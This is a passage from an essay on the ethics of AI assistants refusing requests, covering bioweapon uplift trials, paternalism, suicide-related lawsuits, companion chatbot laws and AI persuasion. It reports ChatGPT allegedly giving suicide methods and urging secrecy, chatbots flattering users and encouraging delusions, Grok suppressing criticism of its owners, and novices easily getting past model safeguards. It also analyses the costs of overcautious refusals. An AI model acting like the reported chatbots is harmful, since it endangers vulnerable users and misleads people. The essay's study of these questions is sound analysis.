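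All of these studies looked at single requests rather than conversations. Request C would often come up in the middle of a long exchange, and an assistant might respond well to the first message but divert the person to a help line after the tenth. A user who is refused may also get an answer by rephrasing the request or explaining why they are asking. Testing one message at a time can therefore make an assistant look more or less restrictive than it is.

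Refusal rates also leave out the questions that people never ask. Someone whose assistant has twice declined to discuss a subject may stop raising it, and the refusal rate will then fall even though the restriction affects them as much as before. A company that looks only at its own logs could take that fall as a sign that users are satisfied. Kireyev and Vitorino's model accounts for such discouragement by letting the possibility of a refusal influence whether a person makes a risky request at all.

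None of these studies followed people after a refusal to see whether they got help elsewhere. In the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every poem and flyer, so an Australian whose request Claude had refused could have quickly got the same flyer from either model. Switching is harder for someone who uses a model through their employer's software or a charity's website, because they may not know which company's model they are using and usually cannot choose another.

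## When does preventing harm to others justify a refusal?

Almost everyone thinks an assistant should refuse request D, which asks for instructions for a biological weapon, because of what the user might do to other people. But preventing harm to others could justify many more refusals. The argument in request A might win converts who later act on it, and the poem in request B might start a riot. Anyone who wants to refuse D and still help with A and B needs a reason to treat these harms differently.

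### Persuasion and instruction

The best-known example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought the press should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or for handing it round the mob on a placard. The difference is that the mob is ready to act on the opinion at once. Mill thought speech had to instigate a harmful act before the state could restrict it; harm alone was not enough, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* notes.

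A conversation with an assistant is usually more like reading the newspaper. The student in request A is probably alone, has time to think, and can ask for the opposing case in the next message. A request for a speech to a crowd already gathered outside somebody's home would be different, though the assistant would only know about the crowd if the user said so.

In 1972, the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that a government cannot use two kinds of harm as reasons to restrict speech. The first is the harm people suffer simply by coming to believe something false. The second is the harm listeners cause when the speaker contributed only by persuading them that an act was worth doing. If a speaker convinces a listener that robbing banks is justified, and the listener robs one, Scanlon's view is that the listener weighed the speaker's reasons and made his own decision. He argued that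 autonomous people would not let a state decide for them what to believe or which reasons to act on.

Scanlon did not extend this protection to people who supply the means of doing harm, such as an accomplice who tells a robber the combination of a safe. He imagined a bitter inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas at home, and thought the state could stop him from handing out the recipe just as it could stop him from handing out the gas. The inventor can contribute to a killing without persuading anyone, because someone who uses the recipe may have decided to kill before reading it.

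On this principle, what a convert might do doesn't justify a state in ordering the refusal of request A. The exception does cover request D, which is for the recipe itself. It lets the state count the harm, but the state must still weigh that harm against the value of the information, so it can't ban everything that might help a criminal. Most countries, for example, tolerate manuals for locksmiths even though they also help burglars.

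Scanlon distinguished between giving people reasons to cause harm and giving them the means to do it. He was writing about governments, but a developer can make the same distinction. OpenAI's policy against answers that materially lower the barrier to harm is largely a rule about providing the means.

By 1979, Scanlon doubted his own principle, because a state that may never count the harm of false belief seems unable to protect people from deceptive advertising. He had treated autonomy as a limit on which reasons a government could consider. He now thought it was one interest among several, which belonged to speakers, audiences and bystanders, and that audiences sometimes benefit from restrictions. He still wanted strong protection for political expression, partly because governments have a stake in what people say about them. His later view therefore gives a developer more room to refuse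 to write misleading advertisements, but hardly weakens the case for helping with request B.

### Fiction, security research and history

Some requests combine exploring an idea with getting the means to act on it. A novelist might ask an assistant for a scene in which a character poisons a rival. The scene can usually convince readers without usable instructions, so the assistant can write it and leave them out. But someone who wants the instructions could make the same request, so it would be better for the assistant to consider whether the technical details would work outside the story than to rely on the request being labeled fiction.

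Security research is a harder case, because researchers often prove that a flaw in a program is real by writing code that exploits it, and attackers can use the same code. Whether the code is safe to provide depends mostly on who is asking and whose computers they mean to test, and an assistant can rarely check either.

It is hard to decide how much detail to give in answers about history. A historian may want to know why a past weapons programme failed. An account of its money troubles and feuding scientists is harmless, but a precise enough account of its technical mistakes would also help someone avoid repeating them.

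In all these cases, it matters how much work the answer would save someone who has already decided to do harm.

In *On Liberty*, Mill considered a similar problem with the sale of poisons, which people buy for useful purposes as well as for murder. He warned that a government's power to prevent crime is easier to abuse than its power to punish it, because almost any freedom can be described as making some crime easier. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would always be expensive and would sometimes make legitimate purchases impossible. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would let honest buyers get the poison while making it much harder for a murderer to escape detection.

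A developer could copy this by answering sensitive questions only for users who identify themselves. Security researchers might not mind, since many already work under their own names. It would be worse for a curious person who doesn't want a company to keep a record of their interest in poisons. The arrangement also depends on the threat of punishment, which may not deter someone who plans to die in an attack.

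Unlike most limits on speech, a refusal prevents the harm in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* observes that a government can take motorbikes off the market but cannot make it impossible to say something, only punish people afterwards. An assistant's refusal is closer to taking motorbikes off the market. This makes it more useful against a catastrophe but harder to challenge, because nobody can break the rule and then defend themselves in court.

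### Kevin Mills on guardrails

In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, Kevin Mills (2024) argues that developers should not have unrestricted authority to decide what counts as misuse. He defines guardrails as restrictions on what a technology can do that prevent people from misusing it, by some standard of misuse. He thinks developers should add them only to prevent accidental misuse, as when an assistant checks that a user really means to delete a folder, or to stop people from violating other people's rights, provided the guardrail is proportionate. In his view, a developer's moral disapproval is not enough. Mills accepts that some misuse is inevitable and thinks it is worth tolerating for the sake of liberty.

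Kevin Mills is concerned partly about who controls AI. The Phillipian's *MIT Postdoctoral Associate Kevin Mills Explores Ethics of Moral Guardrails* (2023) reports a talk in which he recalled that he could take apart and modify the technical platforms he used in the 1990s. Hardly any individual or small company has the computing power and data to build something like ChatGPT, so most people can use such technology only on a few companies' terms. He also worried that pressure on developers to take responsibility for their products, though sometimes justified, would lead them to add more guardrails.

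Kevin Mills's test would not justify refusing the student in request A or the satirist in request B, since neither is violating anyone's rights, but it would allow a refusal of request D. The test is harder to apply to serious harms that don't violate any particular person's rights. If someone uses an assistant to run a thousand fake accounts that praise a candidate, this harms the election, but it is hard to name a voter whose rights any one post violated. One could answer that citizens share a right to a fair election, but the more such rights one recognises, the more guardrails the test permits.

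Accepting some misuse is reasonable if the damage is limited and the law can deal with it afterwards. Police can catch a fraudster and a court can order repayment, but nobody can undo an engineered epidemic. Kevin Mills can accept strict guardrails against such a catastrophe, because he allows proportionate guardrails and says they are sometimes morally obligatory. However, whether a guardrail is proportionate depends on how likely the catastrophe is as well as how bad it would be. His two reasons do not settle how small the risk must become before a developer should stop refusing honest biologists.

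In *Protecting society from AI misuse*, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) start from the harm and argue that some targeted restrictions on AI capabilities will be warranted. Developers or governments might limit who can use certain models and for what purposes, or filter the models' output. Anderljung and colleagues recognise that such measures can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, so they would restrict capabilities when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and the restriction can be targeted. Kevin Mills would presumably agree with them about request D. He has more reason to object to limits on who may use a model, because such limits can exclude people who don't intend to violate anyone's rights.

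A developer might reply to Kevin Mills that developers are free to decide what they make. A publisher of children's books doesn't wrong anyone by leaving out horror stories, and a company that wants its assistant never to write erotica could say that it is making a different product. Mills's definition of a guardrail partly answers this objection. A guardrail blocks something because the developer thinks people ought not to do it. An airline's assistant that discusses only flights doesn't meet this definition, because the airline built it for a narrow job and is not trying to prevent misuse. But companies can easily describe a guardrail as product design, and sometimes that description will be accurate.

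Whether users have an alternative seems more important. Mill thought that society could leave sellers free because buyers were equally free to go elsewhere. This is a good defence of a small company whose assistant has dozens of rivals, but it is weak when two or three companies supply nearly everyone and all refuse the same things. Users now have more choice than Kevin Mills expected in 2023, since open-source models compete for many of the riskier requests. His argument is therefore most persuasive against a dominant, general-purpose assistant.

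### What assistants add

Refusing request D prevents harm only if the assistant's help would have given the user some uplift, meaning that it would have made them more able to cause that harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of uplift. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters.

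For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how a scientist might produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Some results suggested that the models helped. On a basic task, growing cells, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled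 people's chances or reduced them by about a quarter.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models thought the models were less useful at the end than they had near the start. On one of the harder tasks, the models often got technical details wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices only had to solve problems on a computer. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology questions and exercises, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices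 using them.

Zhang and colleagues' design was weaker in some ways. Only ten people answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Everyone knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, these weaknesses probably don't explain most of the gap between the two studies. A person can find the right answer on a screen and still fail at the bench, where they need steady hands, practice and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

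Zhang and colleagues found that nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. A refusal is hard to justify if it hinders an honest student but not a determined attacker. But the participants could switch between several developers' models, so one permissive model may have been enough. Attackers can also switch models, which limits what any one company achieves by being strict.

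According to Zhang and colleagues, internal tests at Anthropic found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But earlier uplift studies were much smaller than the two later ones, sometimes including as few as eight to ten people. Neither of the later studies tested trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. Biologists might gain more from a missing piece of knowledge, or gain nothing because they already know it.

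### Anthropic's pause

Both studies used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) writes that AI is now surpassing human capabilities in one field after another. He argues that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

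In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, he disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that these filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted that decision, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

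Pausing release is a much broader restriction than refusing request D, because it also keeps the new models from people who would have made requests A, B and C. But those people can still use the models Anthropic has already released, and nobody relies on the new ones yet. Kevin Mills's test could permit such a pause if it is temporary and nothing narrower would work. Amodei's explanation is that the narrower measure, a good enough filter, isn't ready yet.

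Better filters would therefore help users as well as protect the public. If a filter can reliably distinguish a weapon-maker's question from a student's, the company can release the model and refuse fewer people. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how far its filters fall short. Amodei describes the company's delays as costly, though Nolan reports that its shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

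### Weighing a rare catastrophe

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to put a strict filter on biology questions. The filter will wrongly refuse many honest people and will occasionally stop someone dangerous. To compare the two, one can measure both in hours. The hours of life that the filter saves each year are, on average:

*H* × *q* × (*u* − 1) × *e*

The figures below are invented, except for *u*, which is Hong and colleagues' central estimate:

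- *H* is the harm of a successful attack. If it kills 10,000 people and each loses 40 years, the total is about 3.5 billion hours.
- *q* is the yearly chance of such an attack if nobody had an AI assistant, say 1 in 1,000.
- *u* is how many times as likely an unfiltered assistant makes the attack, here 1.4.
- *e* is the share of the added risk that the filter removes, say half.

The filter then saves an average of 700,000 hours a year. If it also refuses a million legitimate requests a year, and each refusal wastes half an hour of a user's time, users lose 500,000 hours a year. The filter is worth having, even though it prevents only one attack every 5,000 years and wrongly refuses five billion requests in that time.

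This result changes easily. Each row of the table changes one estimate and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Hours saved per year | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | 500,000 |
| Uplift is 2.62, the top of the trial's range | 2.8 million | 500,000 |
| Uplift is 0.74, the bottom of the range | −455,000 | 500,000 |
| The filter removes only a tenth of the added risk | 140,000 | 500,000 |
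| An attack is ten times less likely | 70,000 | 500,000 |
| An attack kills a million people | 70 million | 500,000 |
| Each wrongful refusal costs five hours | 700,000 | 5 million |

The uncertainty in a single trial is enough to reverse the answer. At the bottom of the range, the assistant makes attackers less likely to succeed, so a filter that keeps them from using it does harm. The trial is also a crude basis for the estimate, because success at laboratory tasks is only part of carrying out an attack, and an assistant might encourage more people to try. The largest number in the table comes from assuming a worse attack, and the severity of an attack is one of the hardest things to estimate.

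Wrongful refusals can also cause rare, severe harm. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year and the filter's refusals together delay it by one day, nearly three people die who would have lived. That is a loss of about 960,000 hours of life, more than the filter saves on the original estimates. A developer that counts unlikely disasters from answering should also count those from refusing, and should give working biologists some way around the filter.

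One may also doubt whether small losses should be added up this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagined a technician in severe pain, trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast, and Scanlon argued that they should do so at once, however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, no number of lost half-hours could outweigh someone's death. But the technician's suffering is certain, while the filter removes a small risk, and people accept small risks of death for convenience whenever they allow cars on the road.

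If a possible harm is large enough, it can make almost any refusal look justified, however unlikely the harm is. Somebody could argue that request A has a one in a billion chance of producing a future dictator who kills millions, and multiply that chance by the number of deaths. Scanlon's 1972 principle rules out this argument because it excludes harm that comes about only by persuading someone. His later view is less strict, but under it a government's prediction about where an argument might lead would still be a very poor reason to suppress it. A developer can therefore use this kind of calculation for request D without having to do so for request A.

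## May an assistant refuse for the user's own good?

Request C comes from a person in distress who wants to talk through thoughts of suicide, and the main danger is to that person. A developer that makes its assistant refuse to protect that person is being paternalistic, which means limiting what someone can do, without their consent, for their own good.

The case for refusing request D is that a biological weapon would kill people who never accepted the risk, and the user can't accept it for them. That reason does not apply to a competent adult who accepts a risk only to their own health. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them to do anything. On his view, an adult who asks how to fast for a week should get a warning and an answer, even if the developer thinks fasting is foolish. One could object that nobody risks only themselves,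 since a death devastates a family. But if grief counted as the kind of harm to others that justifies interference, the same argument would forbid mountaineering.

Mill's rule is stricter than most people's views. Many countries make drivers wear seat belts, because people are bad at judging small risks, a belt is little trouble to wear and death is permanent. The main argument against such laws is that adults usually know their own lives better than whoever makes the rule. This is a particular problem for a developer, whose rule covers millions of people it has never met. Paternalism can also be insulting, even when it is right about the danger.

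A refusal is milder than a seat-belt law, because the user can ask someone else and faces no fine. The developer may also have a reason that isn't paternalistic, just as a pharmacist may refuse to tell a customer what dose is fatal because they don't want to contribute to a death. That is a good reason to withhold methods of suicide from anyone, but the person in request C has not asked for a method.

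### When people may not be choosing freely

Mill imagined someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge only might collapse, the passer-by should warn them and let them decide. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later defended a similar position as "soft" paternalism, which allows people to interfere with a choice that isn't really voluntary, or to interfere just long enough to find out whether it is.

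Children are the easiest exception to defend, since adults already make many decisions for them. But under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, children also have freedom of thought, and parents should guide them in a way that suits their developing abilities. So a rule that makes sense for a seven-year-old may be far too strict for a 16-year-old.

A suicidal crisis often passes, so keeping a method out of reach for a night may serve what the person will want next week. This is a reason for delay, but it doesn't show that the person can't reason or that others should stop listening to them.

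Someone losing touch with reality may feel entirely sure of themselves. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, blames ChatGPT's design for delusions he suffered at 48. In a December 2025 letter to technology companies, published by the Iowa Attorney General, 42 state attorneys general write that chatbots encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they were not delusional, and that this harmed people with no earlier vulnerability as well as children and the mentally ill.

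An assistant can't diagnose anyone, and an eccentric theory is not a symptom. But the harm in these cases comes from the assistant agreeing with the user, so the natural remedy is for it to disagree and explain why. Unlike a refusal, this treats the user as someone who can still respond to reasons.

### Refusing to protect what people believe

Some refusals aim to protect a user's beliefs, and philosophers call this epistemic paternalism. Alvin Goldman's example, from 1991, was a judge who withholds evidence from a jury to help it reach the correct verdict. Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, uses a definition that Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposed in 2013. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

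- it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit;
- nobody consulted them about whether to interfere;
- it aims, at least partly, to leave them epistemically better off, for instance with fewer false beliefs.

Suppose a student asks for the strongest case for a repugnant view (request A), and a developer refuses because the student might come to believe the view. The second and third conditions clearly apply. The first is doubtful, because the student can look for the argument in a book, while jurors can't go and find the missing evidence. If every major assistant refused the same request, the student would be closer to the juror's position.

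Ahlstrom-Vij argues that epistemic paternalism is justified because people are biased and overconfident, so they rarely restrain themselves when they should. Aird adds evidence that restrictions can work on a large scale, citing a study in which the sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75 percent after the company banned advertising by fake news sites. That figure does not measure what people believed.

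The usual objections to protecting people from bad information are that the protector may be wrong and that people who never meet a bad argument don't learn to answer one. Aird raises a different problem. Only governments and very large companies can shield a whole population from misinformation, but these are the institutions people have least reason to trust with the job. Social media companies profit from keeping users' attention, whether or not the content is true, and governments have lied to their own citizens. Goldman himself urged caution about state control of information.

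Aird considers the reply that a government which uses such powers to hide corruption is no longer practising epistemic paternalism, since it isn't trying to improve anyone's beliefs. He answers that the powers exist only because someone created them to improve people's beliefs. This seems right and is a good reason to keep developers from deciding which political arguments adults can handle. He also concludes that nobody can effectively combat misinformation, but this is too strong, because there are other ways to do it, such as fact-checking. An assistant can give the student the argument and then the best reply to it, an option that Goldman's judge lacked.

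### The lawsuits over harm to users

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him detailed information about methods, urged him to keep his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

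The lawyers blame a change in OpenAI's policy. Its guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. In May 2024, the company told it to give users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers allege that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in TIME that these allegations changed the case from one about reckless indifference to one about intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

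According to *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a press summary of the family's case, Adam had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, and 1.6 percent of them contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and 17 percent did. The timing fits the lawyers' account, but someone whose condition was getting worse might have talked about self-harm more under either policy.

Much of what the parents describe would also have broken the May 2024 rules, which told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. The parents' lawyers reply that the rules contradicted each other, because ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. Crisis counsellors do this every day, so the instructions are compatible, but a model that tends to please its users may not be able to follow both.

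OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its answer to the lawsuit that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help (Claims Journal, 2025). Futurism quotes a passage in which the company argued that his "misuse" of the product contributed to his death. After his parents sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress.

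The parents want the court to order refusals that nobody can circumvent when users ask about suicide methods, and an automatic cutoff for conversations about self-harm. The refusals would hardly affect the person in request C, but the cutoff would probably end that person's conversation.

A San Francisco court is now handling Raine together with similar cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists adults aged 23, 26 and 48 among the people the cases concern, so protections only for minors would not have covered everyone. In August 2026, the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

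State governments have also sued over chatbot harm. Kentucky filed the first state suit, against Character.AI, in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main claim is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states say that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, especially to parents, while it assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced new private suits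 the same week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same report predicts that OpenAI will argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, a question *Garcia* left open, and that the people harmed were already in crisis. The company launched a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the state suits may predate it. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended, and wants OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product.

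The states are relying on consumer protection law, which punishes false claims about a product. A company could meet part of their complaint by describing the risks honestly, and for competent adults an honest warning is better than a refusal. But the states also want changes to how ChatGPT works. If a company responded by having the assistant end every conversation about suicide, it would still fail to discourage anyone from killing themselves.

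### What companion chatbot laws require

California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Under the text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, a company may offer such a chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the company must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish the details. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the company must say that it isn't one.

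Known minors get more protection. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* explains that companies must give them a reminder every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

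New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out the law's central duty to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, users of any age must be reminded at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day.

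Neither law requires companies to end a conversation. New York's wording leaves room for a careful conversation, but California's is a problem because "suicide content" could mean instructions or any frank discussion. A cautious company will probably choose the broader reading. The annual report may also create the wrong incentive, since a company can raise its number of referrals without helping anybody.

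China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services grew out of a more interventionist draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. The draft required providers to watch for emotional dependence, to remind users to take a break after two hours and to get a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A trained person might well save a life this way, but the provider would also be exposing the suicidal thoughts of users who chose a chatbot because they could not bear to tell another person.

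The same draft banned content that endangers national security or damages the country's honour. Index on Censorship reports that Chinese officials have tested AI models to weed out criticism of the government. Aird's problem arises here because the state that protects lonely users also decides what they may read about the government.

### What helps a person in distress

Research suggests that talking about suicide does not in itself make it more likely, which weakens the simplest reason for refusing request C. In 2014, Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking people about suicide significantly increased their suicidal thoughts. The review doesn't show that months of conversation about suicide with an agreeable chatbot are safe, because they are very different from a few questions from a researcher.

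There is some evidence that help lines work. In a 2007 study of more than 1,000 suicidal callers in the United States, Gould and colleagues found that callers were less suicidal by the end of the call. The study had no comparison group, and everyone in it had already decided to phone. Showing someone a help line's number is a much weaker form of help. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, those messages were not enough. Edelson PC argues that they did harm by creating a false impression of safety while the rest of the conversation carried on.

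The most encouraging evidence for continuing the conversation comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, people who had access to it for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list. But the researchers designed Therabot for treatment and supervised its use, and almost any attention may help people more than a waiting list does.

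A general assistant offers less assurance. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* quotes the suicide prevention expert Shelby Rowe, who doubts that AI understands people well enough to recognise distress and respond properly. She adds that having humans monitor the conversations would raise privacy concerns. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, which isolated people are likely to have.

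None of these studies directly compares refusal, referral and conversation, and figures on deaths among users can't replace that comparison. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. He multiplied the number of suicides worldwide by the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, so his estimate doesn't measure whether the conversations helped or harmed.

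On this evidence, a careful conversation that includes a referral is a better default than a refusal or a referral alone. That judgment could change if a good trial found that long conversations with general assistants leave people worse off.

### The cost of cutting someone off

Lawsuits seldom record the harm to someone who loses a conversation that was helping them. Rules that end conversations also affect people who are in no danger. In the Raine complaint, Adam says he sees life as meaningless and asks what philosophy this belongs to, and ChatGPT tells him about absurdism and existential nihilism. His parents' lawyers present the exchange as part of his decline, and in hindsight it may have been. But philosophy students regularly ask the same question. An assistant that refused to discuss it would fail those students, and would teach a troubled teenager to keep such thoughts to himself.

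People also mind being treated as irrational. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit. A filter that sends users to a help line whenever they mention a psychiatric diagnosis has a similar effect, since nothing they say about how they feel can change the result. A wrong guess about a user does less damage if the assistant asks a question before acting on it.

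### The retirement of GPT-4o

Adam Raine used GPT-4o, and his parents' lawyers blame its memory, humanlike manner and flattery for his dependence on it. Other users loved the model for some of the same qualities. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some wrote that they had lost a friend, and others a writing partner. The company restored it for paying customers within days. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and users protested again.

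Users' grief over losing a model doesn't prove that it was good for them or that they were confused about what it was. Retiring a model because it is old or expensive to run isn't paternalism. But if a company withdraws a model for its users' own good, it has to weigh how the loss will affect the most dependent users, because they are the people it means to protect. Long notice and a way to take saved conversations elsewhere would reduce the harm without keeping the model running.

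### Staying in the conversation, within limits

Respect for an adult's thinking is a reason to let the person in request C talk, including about whether life is worth living, but it doesn't require the assistant to agree. The assistant can argue for staying alive, ask who else knows, and suggest a help line without using it to end the discussion. It should not provide methods, praise a plan or advise secrecy. These limits leave the person free to think about anything and would have ruled out most of the conduct the Raine family describes.

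When the user is a minor, the hardest question is whether to tell the parents. The Raines understandably want OpenAI to report minors' suicidal thoughts to their parents. But a teenager who expects a report may say nothing, and for some teenagers the trouble comes from home. An alert is easier to justify when there are signs of immediate danger than when a teenager has only mentioned a dark thought, and teenagers should know the rule before they start typing.

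If a user seems to be losing touch with reality, the assistant can keep talking with them but stop building on the belief that raised the concern. For example, it might refuse to add to the user's account of a supposed conspiracy, and offer to go through the evidence or suggest showing it to someone the user trusts. If the assistant is wrong and the user is sane but has an odd theory, they will be somewhat irritated but can still argue back.

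Adults can also set limits for themselves. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could tell an assistant never to count calories for them, and its refusal wouldn't be paternalistic because they asked for it. The harder case is when they ask the assistant late one night to drop the rule. If they agreed in advance to a day's delay before the setting changes, that would give weight to their earlier decision and still leave the final one to them.

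## Can assistants themselves threaten freedom of thought?

An assistant that answered every question could still interfere with its users' thinking. It could steer them towards a view without their noticing, and the company that runs it could record everything they asked. Several writers on freedom of thought worry more about these dangers than about refusals, and they see the right mainly as a reason to regulate AI.

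ODIHR argues that states have a duty to create conditions in which people can think freely, and that a few large companies now shape those conditions with little democratic oversight. It cites research in which people trusted machines more than they trusted other people. Users who trust an assistant this much are unlikely to question its answers, and they usually can't find out how it reached them. ODIHR wants states to regulate AI throughout its development and use, and to examine its effects on freedom of thought as well as on privacy and free expression.

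Alegre relies most heavily on the right's absolute status. She wants lawmakers to identify practices that violate it and ban them for both companies and governments. Her main targets are systems that infer people's emotions or personalities from their data and use the results to influence them. Courts have occasionally acted on a similar concern. In 2019, Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let political parties collect data on people's political opinions for their campaigns. The Court treated data protection both as a right in itself and as a safeguard for ideological freedom, the Spanish equivalent of freedom of thought.

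Radsch objects that no law requires a chatbot to act in its user's interest, as a lawyer must act in a client's. A company may design an assistant to sell things or to protect its owner's reputation. Her example is xAI's Grok, which briefly suppressed unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, who controls the company. She wants the law to prohibit cognitive manipulation and to require AI agents to serve the people who use them. She doesn't expect voluntary promises to achieve this, because she thinks the market rewards companies for doing the opposite.

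*AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle, covert influence on what users think or decide, without their full awareness, whether or not anyone intended it. Biased training data can have this effect, and so can rewarding the wrong answers during training. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had unintentionally made the model excessively flattering. The definition covers such accidents, but it also covers ordinary answers, because every answer includes some points and leaves out others, and no reader is fully aware of how that selection affects them. A regulator would need a further test to separate manipulation from an ordinary answer.

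### How well assistants persuade

Assistants can change people's political opinions, at least in conversations devoted to politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking for about nine minutes with one of 19 models. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points towards the position it argued for, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

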